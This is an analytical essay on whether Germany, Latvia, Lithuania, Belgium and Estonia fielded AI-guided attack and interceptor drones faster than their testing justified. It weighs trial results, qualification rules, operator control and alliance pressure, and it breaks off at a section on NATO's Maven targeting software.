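A better test would compare ministries, because the 12-month limit puts the most pressure on those whose trials normally take longer and should hardly matter to those that already finish in eight months. If the plan lowers assurance, the slower ministries should start dropping trials they used to run. Shorter test periods alone would not prove that assurance had fallen, because a ministry can save months by running the same trials at the same time. An auditor would have to compare the conditions each ministry tested before and after June 2025, and how it handled failures.

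## Germany's AI-guided attack drones for its brigade in Lithuania

Germany has so far ordered AI-guided attack drones early without reducing its testing. In February 2026 it signed contracts for two types, four months after one of them had reportedly missed every target in trials. The drones are meant first for the brigade Germany has promised Lithuania, which is due to be fully operational by the end of 2027. Parliament barred the defence ministry from buying them in quantity until they had passed a full set of tests, which were still running in November 2026.

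Both drones are loitering munitions. Helsing, a Munich start-up, makes the HX-2, which weighs 12 kilograms and takes off from a catapult. Stark, a Berlin start-up, makes the Virtus, which takes off vertically and can fly back if it finds nothing to hit. Each company advertises a range of at least 100 kilometres.

### A deadline before the results

In April 2025 the ministry began by buying a large number of drones from two manufacturers for troops to test over an extended period, according to Calibre Defence's *Germany orders loitering munitions from Stark and Helsing*. The ministry said it would decide after the tests how widely to introduce them. A Helsing executive said the armed forces had rearranged their trials schedule to get results by the end of the year (Fiorenza, 2025, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*).

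The budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, set aside up to €150 million in September 2025 without waiting for those results. It wrote that the contract "must be concluded in 2025" so that deliveries and training could begin in 2026 and the brigade could be fully operational by 2027. The committee asked for an "AI-optimised" network of drones that find targets and drones that strike them, according to the resolution quoted in Calibre Defence's *Bundeswehr’s 45th Panzer Brigade to get loitering munitions*.

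In the October trials, Stark's Virtus missed twice at an exercise in Kenya and twice at a test in Germany, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by The Jerusalem Post. One drone in Germany veered off course and came down in a wood, and its battery caught fire. The HX-2 did much better, though accounts of its 17 reported hits conflict. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* places all 17 in the German trial, from 17 launches, while The Jerusalem Post reports only five hits there.

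Stark replied that it had crashed "a hundred times" and that this was how it tested and developed its drones. Two people told the Financial Times that the company had risked only two of its four drones and refused to let soldiers fly them. If so, the trials were also poor evidence of how the Virtus would perform with an army crew.

Both drones flew again in December, at the army's combat training centre on the Altmark range. General Carsten Breuer, the head of the armed forces, then put each drone's probability of destroying a target above 90 per cent and said this was enough to start buying. If the Virtus had already been that good in October, the chance of four misses in a row would have been roughly one in 10,000. Either Stark had fixed something in two months or the December test was easier. Breuer's figure is hard to judge without the number of launches, which the armed forces do not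 appear to have published. In a test of five launches, for example, a drone that hits only half the time would still hit all five targets about 3 per cent of the time.

Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, missed out on the first contracts because it had not produced a working demonstrator, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DroneXL (2026). In February 2026 the Financial Times obtained the contract documents, which gave Helsing and Stark €269 million each. DroneXL reports that options could raise Helsing's total to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion, and that the newspaper could not establish why Stark's ceiling was almost twice as high. Documents seen by Reuters scheduled the first batch for early 2027, according to Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026). The budget committee approved about €540 million of initial orders on 25 February.

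### What parliament required

Under both contracts, each drone had to meet set qualification standards before the ministry could spend the full contract sum, and the ministry had no duty to order the optional quantities, according to osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones*. Qualification is the formal proof that a weapon is safe, works and has the effect the armed forces asked for. The committee's agenda, Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), still lists both contracts as "series procurement", a term that suggests the weapons were already finished.

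Because of this condition, the firm orders by November 2026 covered only the munitions needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), which cites the German defence news site hartpunkt. The first contracts were reportedly for 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus drones (Großwald, *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*). Germany could therefore still decline to buy most of these drones.

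The committee also capped each contract at €1 billion. Orders beyond the cap need fresh parliamentary approval, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Großwald describes a stricter rule, with a new vote before every further order. Lawmakers said they were worried about "billions in de facto budget commitments", according to a Reuters quotation carried by DroneXL (2026). The cap applies however well the drones perform, so it is only an indirect safeguard on quality, but it gives the committee a chance to ask about test results before approving orders above the cap.

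An innovation clause requires both companies to offer the armed forces their latest technology, because jamming methods change quickly and a drone bought in 2026 could be useless by 2028. But a Virtus that qualified with one version of its target-recognition software could be delivered two years later with another, which the original tests would not cover. It is unclear whether the contracts require a new test after each update. In the Bundestag's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government told parliament that it uses contracts to influence how companies train AI software for the armed forces, but it did not mention retesting.

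### What a hit on a truck measures

AI helps these drones navigate without satellite signals and picks out possible targets in the camera image. Once the operator has approved a target, the AI steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. The defence ministry says the operator keeps control throughout the engagement.

In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Black said his crew normally flies to a target that a reconnaissance drone has already found. The HX-2 can also identify targets by itself. The pilot then confirms the software's choice, and the drone flies the rest of the way alone. Black said the software still could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed, so a crew relying on it might waste a drone on a wreck.

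As far as the public record shows, the German trials mainly measured whether a drone flew into a target that someone had assigned to it. Video from the December tests shows drones diving at a truck-sized target. This properly tests steering but says little about recognition, because software that labelled every large vehicle as hostile would do equally well if there was only one vehicle on the range.

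In an example with invented numbers, a drone searches an area with 200 vehicles, 20 of them enemy trucks. Its software correctly flags 90 per cent of the enemy trucks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other vehicles. The operator would then see 18 enemy trucks and 18 tractors, ambulances or allied vehicles, all flagged. A trial with a lone truck would measure how often the software detects enemy trucks, but not how often it wrongly flags other vehicles. The operator might reject all 18 mistakes, but would have to judge them from the drone's camera, perhaps in bad weather and with little time.

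Accurate steering in the final seconds doesn't help if jamming cuts the video link before the operator has approved a target. A range test without jamming doesn't show whether the drone has this problem.

The armed forces are also connecting the munitions to other drones. At Ohrdruf, in central Germany, they tested an AI-supported reconnaissance and strike system for the Lithuania brigade, and in April 2026 they reported good results, according to SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026). Testers would have to check the whole chain, because one drone can pass an error to the next.

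### The HX-2 in Ukraine and Lithuania

Germany has paid for thousands of Helsing drones for Ukraine, which gives it combat evidence that a test range cannot provide. Much of the early evidence was unfavourable. In January 2026 Politico reported that Helsing's HX-2 had hit its target in 5 of 14 attempts in the Donbas, citing an internal report by the German defence ministry. Bloomberg reported the same month that Ukraine had paused further orders after tests at the front. Only a quarter of the drones in those tests took off, and some of the promised AI components were missing, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*, which summarises the Bloomberg report. About 40 per cent of the HX-2s delivered to Ukraine were still in storage in November 2025.

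Helsing objected that Bloomberg had relied on an unverified internal document and that it was too early to draw conclusions. In response to the Politico report, the company said it was proud of the HX-2's performance in combat, where the drone had hit a Russian tank, a supply truck and two howitzers despite jamming. It added that the Ukrainian army had approved the drone for use at the front.

A DW reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk try to use an HX-2 in March 2026. The drone's motor failed at the first launch. It took off on a later try, but clouds made navigation difficult and the crew gave up. On its next mission, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and that it was adapting them to changes in Russian jamming. The unit's senior sergeant said Helsing's earlier drone, the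 HF-1, had also started poorly but later hit more than half its targets in the area after the company acted on soldiers' complaints.

In May 2026, American and British soldiers tried the HX-2 drone at Project Flytrap 5.0, an exercise at Pabradė in Lithuania, about 30 kilometres from Belarus. It reportedly hit 15 targets in 17 attempts under active jamming, with two near misses. It is unclear who kept this count or what the targets were. According to razomua.media, Axios found US Army records of at least one HX-2 launch.

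The samples are small, so the table gives the range of true hit rates compatible with each result (95 per cent confidence intervals).

| Trial or deployment | Drone | Reported hits | Compatible true hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya and Germany, October 2025 | Virtus | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Germany, October 2025 (disputed count) | HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 80–100% |
| Donbas, reported January 2026 | HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
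| Lithuania, May 2026 | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |

The HX-2's higher hit rate in Lithuania than in the Donbas is unlikely to be due to chance. If the drone had been equally likely to hit in both places, a gap this large in Lithuania's favor would occur only about three times in a thousand. Helsing may have improved the drone in the meantime. The exercise may also have been easier than combat, because Russian units want the drone to fail and keep changing their methods, while an exercise has to let its participants learn something.

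Ukrainian interest in the HX-2 has since recovered. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reports rising demand among frontline units. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) attributes this demand to speed restrictions on Starlink, the satellite service that many Ukrainian drones use for communication. Units may therefore want the HX-2 as much for its secure radio link as for its accuracy.

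Germany's armed forces modified both drones, so none of this applies directly to the German versions. DroneXL reported in February that neither had been used in combat.

### Qualification and the first deliveries

The Virtus passed its live-warhead tests at the end of August 2026 and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The tests required the drones to hit assigned targets reliably and their warheads to detonate properly. Much of the testing took place at Meppen, the armed forces' own weapons test centre, so Germany was not relying on the manufacturers' demonstrations.

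The rest of the qualification was still under way, according to a procurement office statement in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). The office said the contracts let development, testing, qualification and preparation for use overlap, to save time without waiving any required proof. The contracts also contain criteria for ending the work. Overlap can legitimately save months, but it makes a late failure more awkward, because by then soldiers may have trained on the drone and a brigade may be relying on it.

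The office planned to deliver the first drones at the end of 2026 for training and exercises, and said it would equip the Lithuania brigade from 2027. It is unclear whether any had arrived by early December, or when full qualification will end. Soldiers could receive the training drones before then, but this would be closer to a trial than to fielding, provided the brigade could not take them into combat.

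The budget committee approved Rheinmetall's contract for the FV-014 drone on 15 April 2026, and the company signed it a week later, with a first order worth €300 million. Qualification was to start in the second quarter of 2026 and deliveries in the first half of 2027, according to *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall* (Fiorenza, 2026). In February, the Financial Times had reported that a contract would depend on satisfactory results in tests over the following weeks. The results of those tests are unclear, so this contract has less public evidence behind it than the others.

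Denmark is also buying the Virtus. *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (hartpunkt, 4 December 2026) reported that soldiers of a reconnaissance regiment were the first Danish unit to finish operator training. Denmark would be a useful comparison because it is a NATO member buying the same drone but has no German brigade to equip. However, it is unclear what tests Denmark ran or whether it used Germany's results.

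### Lithuania, Russia and German industry

Germany lagged behind the United States in attack drones. Its army had none in stock when the budget committee acted, while American troops had used small loitering munitions in Afghanistan more than a decade earlier. But German planners were focused mainly on the war in Ukraine. Kohanets and Frolova write that the two drones are modelled on Russia's Lancet and that the units that will use them are a response to gaps the war exposed. American soldiers' trials of the HX-2 in Lithuania also suggest that Germany lagged in how many drones its troops had, not in what its companies could build.

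An alliance commitment shaped the timing. Five months before the vote, the budget committee passed a resolution that named the brigade, gave a date and worked back from it to set a deadline for the contract. The pressure came from Germany's promise to Lithuania, a smaller ally, which the German parliament turned into a purchasing deadline, and not from the alliance's leader. There is no public sign that Washington asked for these drones.

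The ministry placed its trial order two months before allies endorsed NATO's 24-month adoption target, so that target cannot have started the programme. NATO's secret capability targets may have included weapons like these. In April 2026 the government told parliament that credible NATO deterrence, including with AI-supported loitering munitions, was essential to German security, but it was answering a question about an arms race and cited no target.

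Germany would probably have bought attack drones even without the brigade. The army plans six batteries, the first by 2027 and five more by 2029, so most of the programme falls after the brigade's deadline. Reuters describes the purchase as part of the rearmament that followed Russia's attack on Ukraine. Russia is also the reason for having a brigade in Lithuania, so the effect of the threat is hard to separate from that of the alliance. Germany wanted the drones because of the threat, and it wanted the first ones by 2027 because of its commitment to Lithuania.

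Support for German industry may explain why three companies got contracts. Helsing and Stark received equal first orders despite very different results in October, and Rheinmetall's contract followed less than two months after those orders were approved. Tassev, writing in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, scoffed that the ministry thought something had to be left over for the country's biggest arms maker. But a buyer worried about failure would also want more than one supplier, and the equal contracts came after the better results in December. The alliance-backed NATO Innovation Fund has invested in Stark and so has a financial interest in the sale, but no evidence has emerged that it influenced the decision.

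Germany loosened its borrowing rules in 2025, and Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, promised €10 billion for drones over the following years. The ministry could therefore afford to sign contracts with several companies and test their drones afterwards. With a tight budget, it might have waited to see which drone worked before signing anything.

The evidence does not show that Germany tested less than its own rules required. When the October trials went badly, the armed forces tested again, and the contracts came two months after the committee's end-of-2025 deadline. Rheinmetall lost its place in the first round because it had no working drone. Germany, which had given up the Euro Hawk over certification, made series orders conditional on passing tests. Denmark, by contrast, had accepted the Sperwer after a failed factory test. Germany did rush to sign contracts and overlapped the stages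 of work.

If the drones have not completed qualification by the brigade's 2027 deadline, the ministry could deliver them late, restrict them to training or qualify them on less evidence. The pass marks for target recognition and resistance to jamming do not appear to be public, so the ministry could lower them without openly breaking its rules, and outsiders might not notice. The government has told parliament that its risk management for military AI considers the risks of not using a system as well as the risks of using it. For a brigade stationed close to Belarus and Russia, that could be an argument for taking the drones before the tests are finished.

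## Interceptor drones in Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Belgium

Latvia had less time than Germany, whose brigade can wait until 2027 for its attack drones. Drones crashed on Latvian territory in May 2026, and within weeks Latvia planned to have soldiers on the Russian border with interceptor drones, small drones built to bring down other drones. Blaze, the better known of its two models, had been on the market for a year, and Latvia does not appear to have published any test results for it. Latvia therefore comes closer than Germany to fielding a less-assured system. But the pressure came from stray drones and a government crisis, and there is no public sign that an ally asked for the deployment. Allies may still have contributed by failing to deliver air defence they had promised.

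### How Blaze works

Origin Robotics, a company founded in Riga in 2022, makes Blaze, a drone with four rotors. An interception has four steps:

1. A radar detects an object.
2. Blaze flies toward it, and computer-vision software finds the object in the camera image, closes in and follows it.
3. An operator decides whether to set off the warhead.
4. The warhead explodes near the target and sprays it with fragments, so Blaze doesn't need to strike it.

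The operator can also cancel the attack and recall Blaze, and the drone can disable itself if something goes wrong, according to Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Belgium buys drone-on-drone tech made in Latvia*. Andris Spruds, then Latvia's defence minister, called the system fully autonomous. That fairly describes the pursuit, but a person still decides whether to detonate.

The radar may pick up a flock of birds or a light aircraft, and the software may lose the target against cloud or start following something else. The operator can catch both mistakes, but only from a camera picture, perhaps at night and with very little time. A full test of Blaze would therefore measure how often operators recognise what they are looking at, as well as how often the drone reaches its target.

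### From the first order to the border

Latvia announced its order in early October 2025, five months after Origin launched Blaze. Belgium followed in November and Estonia shortly afterwards. By January 2026 all three were receiving their first batches, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Origin Robotics starts BLAZE C-UAS drone deliveries to Latvia, Belgium and Estonia* (2026). The Latvian ministry kept the price and quantity secret but confirmed that the drones would go to the eastern border, The Baltic Times reported in *Latvia, Estonia and Belgium receive first Blaze interceptor drones* (2026).

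The official evaluation began only with these deliveries. Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Center was to assess Blaze and decide how the armed forces should use it, and Belgium and Estonia were running similar evaluations. Testing after delivery isn't a shortcut if the drones stay out of service until they pass, but Origin was already describing Blaze as "available for immediate deployment". It also advertised the drone's NATO codification and a warhead that complied with a NATO standard. Codification gives a product a stock number so that allies can order the same item, but it doesn't show that the product works. The warhead's compliance is not evidence about the drone's guidance software.

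Latvia bought more Blaze interceptors before the spring crisis. It signed a framework agreement with Origin Robotics in December 2025, and the cabinet approved the first contract under it on 21 April 2026 (Fiorenza, 2026, *Latvia orders more Blaze interceptor UAVs under framework agreement with Origin Robotics*). The two sides can renegotiate the technical specification every year so that Latvia always gets the latest version, though each version would need its own evaluation.

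On 7 May, two Ukrainian drones crashed in Latvia, one of them into an empty fuel depot, and a third entered the country's airspace and left. Russian jamming had probably thrown them off course. Latvia's government collapsed the same month. On 26 May, Major Modris Kairišs, the head of the competence centre, told reporters that teams of up to four soldiers in off-road vehicles would go to the border within days (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border*). The teams would carry Blaze and an interceptor from Eraser, another Latvian company, and were meant to be operational by early June.

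Kairišs, who ran the body responsible for evaluating Blaze, explained the deployment by what the public and politicians wanted, saying that sending the first teams "will solve the society requirements, politicians' requirements". He also called it an "initial capability" and said that covering the whole border, nearly 400 kilometres long, would take many more teams.

His remark is good evidence about the timing of the deployment but not about the purchase, because Latvia had ordered Blaze seven months before the government fell. A political motive also need not be cynical, since people near the border had good reason to want protection and it is a government's job to respond. But a politician who needs to be seen to act gets most of the credit when the teams arrive, whether or not the evaluation is complete. The small ally in the earlier example had the same incentive, except that here the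 audience was domestic.

### The demonstrations at Sēlija

On the day Kairišs announced the deployment, several companies demonstrated interceptors to NATO staff and officials at Latvia's Sēlija range. Light rain reduced visibility. Eraser's first attempt left the target unharmed, but a later one succeeded. Nordic Air Defence's Kreuger 100 hit its target on the first and third attempts but missed on the second. Ruitenberg reported from the range that Blaze identified, approached and hit a target drone made by another Latvian company.

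One hit in one attempt is compatible with a true hit rate of anything from about 3 to 100 per cent. The companies were also demonstrating to potential customers, against a target they knew was coming and with nothing else in the sky to avoid. Latvia had already chosen the equipment for its first teams, so the results could not have influenced that choice. Eraser's interceptor, which missed its target, was due at the border within days.

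Latvia could not rely on combat experience with Blaze either. In late May, Origin still only hoped to deliver it to Ukraine "soon", while several other companies at Sēlija said their systems had already been tested in Ukraine. The Ukrainian army used another Origin drone, the Beak, but that is a combat drone, not an interceptor.

The competence centre had held Blaze drones since about January, so it may have run many trials without announcing them. Secrecy would be understandable, since publishing the conditions in which an interceptor fails would help anyone trying to get past it.

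### What the teams have done since

Allied fighter jets had the first successes. NATO's Baltic air-policing mission shot down a stray drone over eastern Latvia on 8 June 2026, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Latvijas gaisa telpā sabiedroto iznīcinātāji notrieca ārvalstu bezpilota lidaparātu*. Its jets shot down another on 14 August, according to Euronews' *NATO Baltic Air Policing jets shoot down drone over Latvia* (2026).

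Latvia first used the Blaze interceptor drone against an intruder on 1 November, according to Militarnyi's *Latvia Uses BLAZE Interceptor Drone for First Time Against Unidentified Object* (2026). The armed forces issued an alert at 6:57 p.m. and launched the interceptor, but the object crossed into Russia at 7:16. Three minutes later, soldiers used the self-destruct mechanism to destroy the interceptor near the border so that it would not come down on Russian territory.

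Shortly after midnight the following night, Latvia used interceptor drones again, and allied jets were also in the air. The intruding drone came down in the Balvi district, according to BlackSeaNews' *У Латвії впав дрон, було задіяно авіацію союзників та безпілотники-перехоплювачі*, but the Latvian military did not say that anyone had shot it down.

On 9 November Raivis Melnis, Latvia's new defence minister, apologised because an interceptor had followed a drone the week before without bringing it down. He blamed procedures and possibly a lack of experience, according to nra.lv's *Melnis atklāj, kāpēc neizdevās notriekt Latvijā ielidojušo dronu* (2026). Coordination to keep the interceptor from endangering the pilots of allied aircraft had taken time. Melnis had reviewed the chain of decisions with commanders and removed some of the extra safeguards that Latvia had imposed on itself. Teams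 at the border would have more authority to act, but the command centre could still stop an interception if allied aircraft flew into the area.

If Melnis is right, the weak point was the chain of command, not the computer vision. An exercise with allied jets could have exposed that weakness before a real intrusion. But some of the trouble may have been technical. A minister has reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame a Latvian product, and engineers from Latvian companies spent that week at the border working with soldiers to improve the system.

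Melnis also said that the interception system had been in place since the end of September, as promised, and that soldiers were still learning to use it. It is unclear how this fits with the teams due in early June. Perhaps a few teams went first and a larger system with more radars followed. If the system was really fielded in September, the competence centre had about eight months with Blaze beforehand, and the charge of haste is much weaker.

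Latvia's interceptor teams were also limited by where they were stationed. On the night of 10 November, two drones crossed the eastern border for only a minute or two each, and a third flew the length of Latvia from Lithuania toward Estonia. The armed forces activated interceptor teams and allied jets, but the teams were stationed only in the east, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Naktī uz 11. novembri Latvijas gaisa telpā ielidojuši trīs bezpilota lidaparāti*. Nobody brought the third drone down. Latvia launched an interceptor again on 27 November after another brief incursion, according to BlackSeaNews' *Дрон ненадовго залетів у повітряний простір Латвії, військові запустили перехоплювач*. As of early December, Latvia does not appear to have announced a successful interception by any of these teams.

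### Is a poor interceptor safer than none?

States can defend early fielding by arguing that waiting would have been worse. A stray attack drone may carry explosives, and the one that hit the fuel depot in May could have done far more damage if the tanks had been full. Even an interceptor that often misses will stop some drones.

The reply is sound if interceptors fail only by missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 stray drones cross thinly populated country and each has a 2 per cent chance of killing someone if left alone, which gives two expected deaths. Suppose also that one interceptor is launched at each drone, and that every launch, hit or miss, has a 0.2 per cent chance of killing someone with falling debris. Interceptors that hit half their targets would reduce the expected deaths from 2 to 1.2. If they hit one in ten, the expected deaths would be the same as with no launches.

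Hitting the wrong thing is much worse. If one launch in 500 brought down a light aircraft with four people on board, the 100 launches would add 0.8 expected deaths and cancel the benefit. Testers can estimate a hit rate from a few dozen launches. But to be 95 per cent confident that this kind of mistake happens less than once in 500 launches, they would need about 1,500 launches without one, which is more than a small state is likely to run.

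Most of the protection against hitting an aircraft therefore has to come from procedure: closing airspace, checking with air traffic control, warning allied pilots and having an operator look before detonating. This is why the safeguards that Melnis removed matter more than the miss at Sēlija, though it is unclear what they were. Some may have been duplicate approvals that wasted time and could have kept interceptors from firing at all.

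The risk from an interception also depends on where it happens. The drone that crossed Latvia on the night of 10 November had earlier passed close to Kaunas, Lithuania's second city, where the military held fire because falling wreckage could have hurt people. Farther north, jets tried twice to shoot it down and failed. One missile missed and destroyed itself, and its remains fell in the Biržai district, according to BNS's *Kariuomenė* (2026). Using fighter jets can therefore also drop debris, and a missile is much heavier than a small drone. Over a forest, Blaze might well be safer than a jet.

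Friendly drones complicate the decision to fire, because many of the intruders are friendly. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Balvu novadā notriektais drons bija Ukrainas bezpilota lidaparāts* reports that the drone allied jets destroyed on 14 August was Ukrainian and that Russian electronic warfare had most likely diverted it. Shooting it down was justified, since a lost drone can kill people whoever launched it. Software that could tell a Ukrainian drone from a Russian one would therefore not settle whether to fire. Operators must instead recognise and spare Latvian and allied drones on legitimate flights.

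Kairišs wants to go further and station launch canisters along the border, holding fully automatic interceptors that a command centre could launch remotely. He told Ruitenberg that Latvia was already testing such launchers and that Western countries had to move in this direction because their soldiers are expensive. With nobody on site to check the sky by eye, the operator would depend even more on radar and software, and the procedures would need testing again.

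### Lithuania bought without warheads

Lithuania faces the same stray drones and has also bought interceptors quickly, but its first ones can do little damage. It ordered the Merops system from the American manufacturer Perennial Autonomy through a simplified procurement process. Robertas Kaunas, the defence minister, said that bureaucracy must not stand in the way and that he wanted a "functioning, proven, Ukraine-tested" system. All 48 interceptors in the order come without warheads and with training parachutes, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania joins U.S. and Poland in buying Merops interceptor drones*. Half find their target by its heat and half by its radio signals. The contract also covers training and radar integration.

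This looks like training equipment, so the quick purchase doesn't show that Lithuania cut any tests. Kaunas was relying on evidence from combat in Ukraine, which is better than the evidence Latvia had for Blaze. But Ukraine closed its skies to civil aviation in 2022, so success there is weak evidence of how safely Merops would operate near Vilnius airport.

Lithuania also plans to receive test batches of interceptor drones within six to nine months of signing contracts. Whether they join its air defences will depend on trial results, the defence ministry said in Daily Baltic's *Lithuania flags drone detection gaps as new radars remain years away* (2026). Testing the drones first is careful, but it leaves Lithuania reliant on its existing defences for longer. In November, it depended on allied jets that could not bring down the intruder over Kaunas and Biržai.

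Detection is a more basic problem, because an interceptor can't stop a drone that nobody has detected. The ministry admits that its surveillance systems don't detect small, low-flying objects well enough, and some drones have disappeared from its screens. New short-range sensors will take several years. In the meantime, the ministry and the military want to combine mobile phones, surveillance cameras and other sources in an AI-powered network (Špokas, 2026, *Lithuania seeks AI-powered air defence network after drone incidents*).

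Such a network would be hard to test. A radar manufacturer can measure the range at which its product detects a drone of a given size, but the performance of a network of phones and cameras varies with the weather, the time of day and how many people are nearby, so it has to be tested across the whole country. Lithuania plans to connect its system for combining sensor data to allied data-sharing platforms only later, so the need for interoperability with allies does not seem to be determining its schedule. The delay also gives Lithuania time to find false detections before it passes them on to allies.

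### Belgium and Estonia

Belgium is about 1,500 kilometres from Latvia's Russian border, yet it bought Blaze almost as fast. In early November 2025, drones flew on two consecutive nights near the Kleine Brogel air base, which houses Belgian F-16s and American nuclear weapons. Later that month the government set aside €50 million for counter-drone equipment, including Blaze, which was then six months old. Theo Francken, the defence minister, said on 17 November that the equipment would strengthen Belgium's defences "in a couple of weeks".

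He could not yet have known how Blaze would perform in Belgium, because the national evaluation was still under way in January. But he was promising a delivery, and Belgium may have kept the drones in storage or on a range until the evaluation ended. It is unclear whether Belgian units have ever used Blaze operationally. A warhead that sprays fragments is also harder to justify in Belgium, one of the most densely populated countries in Europe, than in the forests of eastern Latvia.

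The Belgian purchase weakens the idea that states hurry because they are close to Russia. Visible drone intrusions and an embarrassed government seem to be enough to make a state hurry. Belgium and Latvia had both, although the drones crashed in Latvia and disrupted air traffic in Belgium.

Less information is public about Estonia. It ordered Blaze after Belgium did, and by early February 2026 it had received its first drones and was evaluating them. It is unclear whether Estonia has issued them to operational units.

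### The four questions

| | Latvia | Lithuania | Estonia | Belgium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behind its allies? | Yes in air defence, no in making interceptor drones | Yes, in air defence | Yes, in air defence | Yes, in counter-drone defence |
| Did an alliance demand shape the decision? | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign | No public sign, though the base stores American weapons |
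| Testing below its own norm? | Possibly | No sign so far | Unclear | Unclear |
| Same outcome without the alliance? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably |

Latvia has no fighter jets to match those its allies send, but it exports interceptor drones, so whether it is behind depends on which capability is compared. In June 2026, the French army chose an interceptor from a Latvian start-up, in a deal that includes a technology transfer and would let France start its own production within months, according to Lrytas' *Latvių proveržis* (2026). The United States does not clearly lead in this field either. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, while American forces used up years' worth of expensive interceptors in a few weeks against Iranian drones. If Latvia is catching up with any country in interceptor drones, it is Ukraine, which is outside the alliance.

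Latvia had set a standard for testing by assigning the competence centre to evaluate Blaze. It sent out teams whose soldiers were still learning the system, then removed safeguards after a failure, which suggests that it accepted less assurance than it had first planned. Proving this would require the centre's reports, or at least the date on which it approved Blaze for use.

The direct threat best explains the purchases. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an independent Russian news outlet, counted at least 24 drone incidents in the three Baltic states between early 2025 and May 2026. Domestic politics best explains why Latvia announced its teams when it did.

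Industrial policy probably influenced what Latvia bought. Origin had a turnover of only €1.8 million in 2024, so orders from three governments greatly improved its prospects. Latvia's framework agreement is open to other European states and eligible for SAFE, an EU scheme that finances defence purchases. A product that the Latvian army uses is also easier to sell abroad. The American lead in testing standards, whether good or bad, had no obvious bearing on Blaze, but it could matter for Merops, which the United States has also bought.

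### When allies leave a hole

All this counts against the suspected chain, in which the leading ally demands more and the weaker one hurries to comply. But an alliance can also push a state toward less-tested weapons by supplying too little. At the 2023 Vilnius summit, NATO's leaders agreed to rotate modern air-defence systems among members, starting with the eastern flank. *NATO air defence pledge for Baltics* (Špokas, July 2026) reported that NATO had not fulfilled its pledge to the Baltic states, despite positive announcements about a new air-defence mission.

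A small state that has planned around its allies' air defence cannot quickly replace it with an equivalent system, because long-range missile batteries cost too much and take years to arrive. A local start-up can deliver drones in three months, so the state takes those and accepts whatever test evidence exists. The capability gap matters because it limits what the state can get on its own. The state may choose the drones even if no ally asks it to and it doesn't fear abandonment in a future war, because it is already short of help.

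In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a small ally spends little because a large one provides enough, but buys more for itself when others provide less. Latvia's behaviour fits the second case. Latvia planned to spend €50 million on drones in 2026, up from €20 million the year before.

However, the evidence for this mechanism is thin. Allied jets did come to Latvia's aid, and they are the only forces known to have shot down drones over the country in 2026. Germany and Britain sent help to Belgium in November 2025, and Belgium bought Blaze anyway. The promised systems might not have solved the problem either. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, estimates that a Shahed-type attack drone costs $15,000 to $50,000, while the interceptors used against such drones in the Middle East cost $1 million to $12 million each. Latvia would therefore have wanted cheaper interceptors even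 if its allies had supplied a full set of missile batteries.

If allied air defences arrive, Latvia's response would be one test of whether the shortfall caused its haste. If it did, Latvia should become more willing to hold back new versions of Blaze until they pass their tests. If Latvia keeps fielding them at the same speed, the stray drones and the voters were probably enough to explain the haste.

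The two mechanisms also call for different remedies. If an ally's demands for contributions cause the haste, the ally could ask for test results too. That would do little for a state trying to fill a gap in its defences, which might reasonably answer that it has nothing else to use. Allies would help that state more by lending it a system that has already passed its trials, or by sending jets and crews to practise with its interceptor teams. Joint practice would also deal with the coordination problem that Melnis described, which neither Latvia nor its allies can test alone.

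## Targeting and command software shared with the United States

Latvia could choose an interceptor drone without asking whether it suited American forces. Allies have less freedom in choosing command software, because a headquarters running a joint operation needs data from every army taking part. If interoperability pushes allies toward less-tested AI anywhere, it should do so with command software. NATO bought the American military's main targeting software quickly and has disclosed almost nothing about its accuracy. But Germany and France have declined to buy it for their own forces. Where test evidence is thin, the United States may be as much the cause as any ally's wish to catch up.

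### From sensor data to a proposed target

The American company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System. It processes data from satellites, radars and other sensors to give officers a picture of the battlefield and speed up their decisions, according to Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*. Getting from raw data to a strike takes roughly five steps:

1. The software gathers images, radar tracks and reports that armies usually keep in separate systems.
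2. Computer-vision models search the images and video for objects such as vehicles, and label them.
3. The software puts each detection on a map and links it to other data about the same object, such as a radio signal from the same spot.
4. Staff review the detections and turn some of them into proposed targets. The software can suggest which weapon could reach each one.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

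The software can introduce errors before anyone reviews its output. If a satellite and a drone photograph the same tank ten minutes apart, the map may show two tanks. The software may also attach a radio signal to the wrong vehicle. Testing the image classifier by itself would not catch either mistake.

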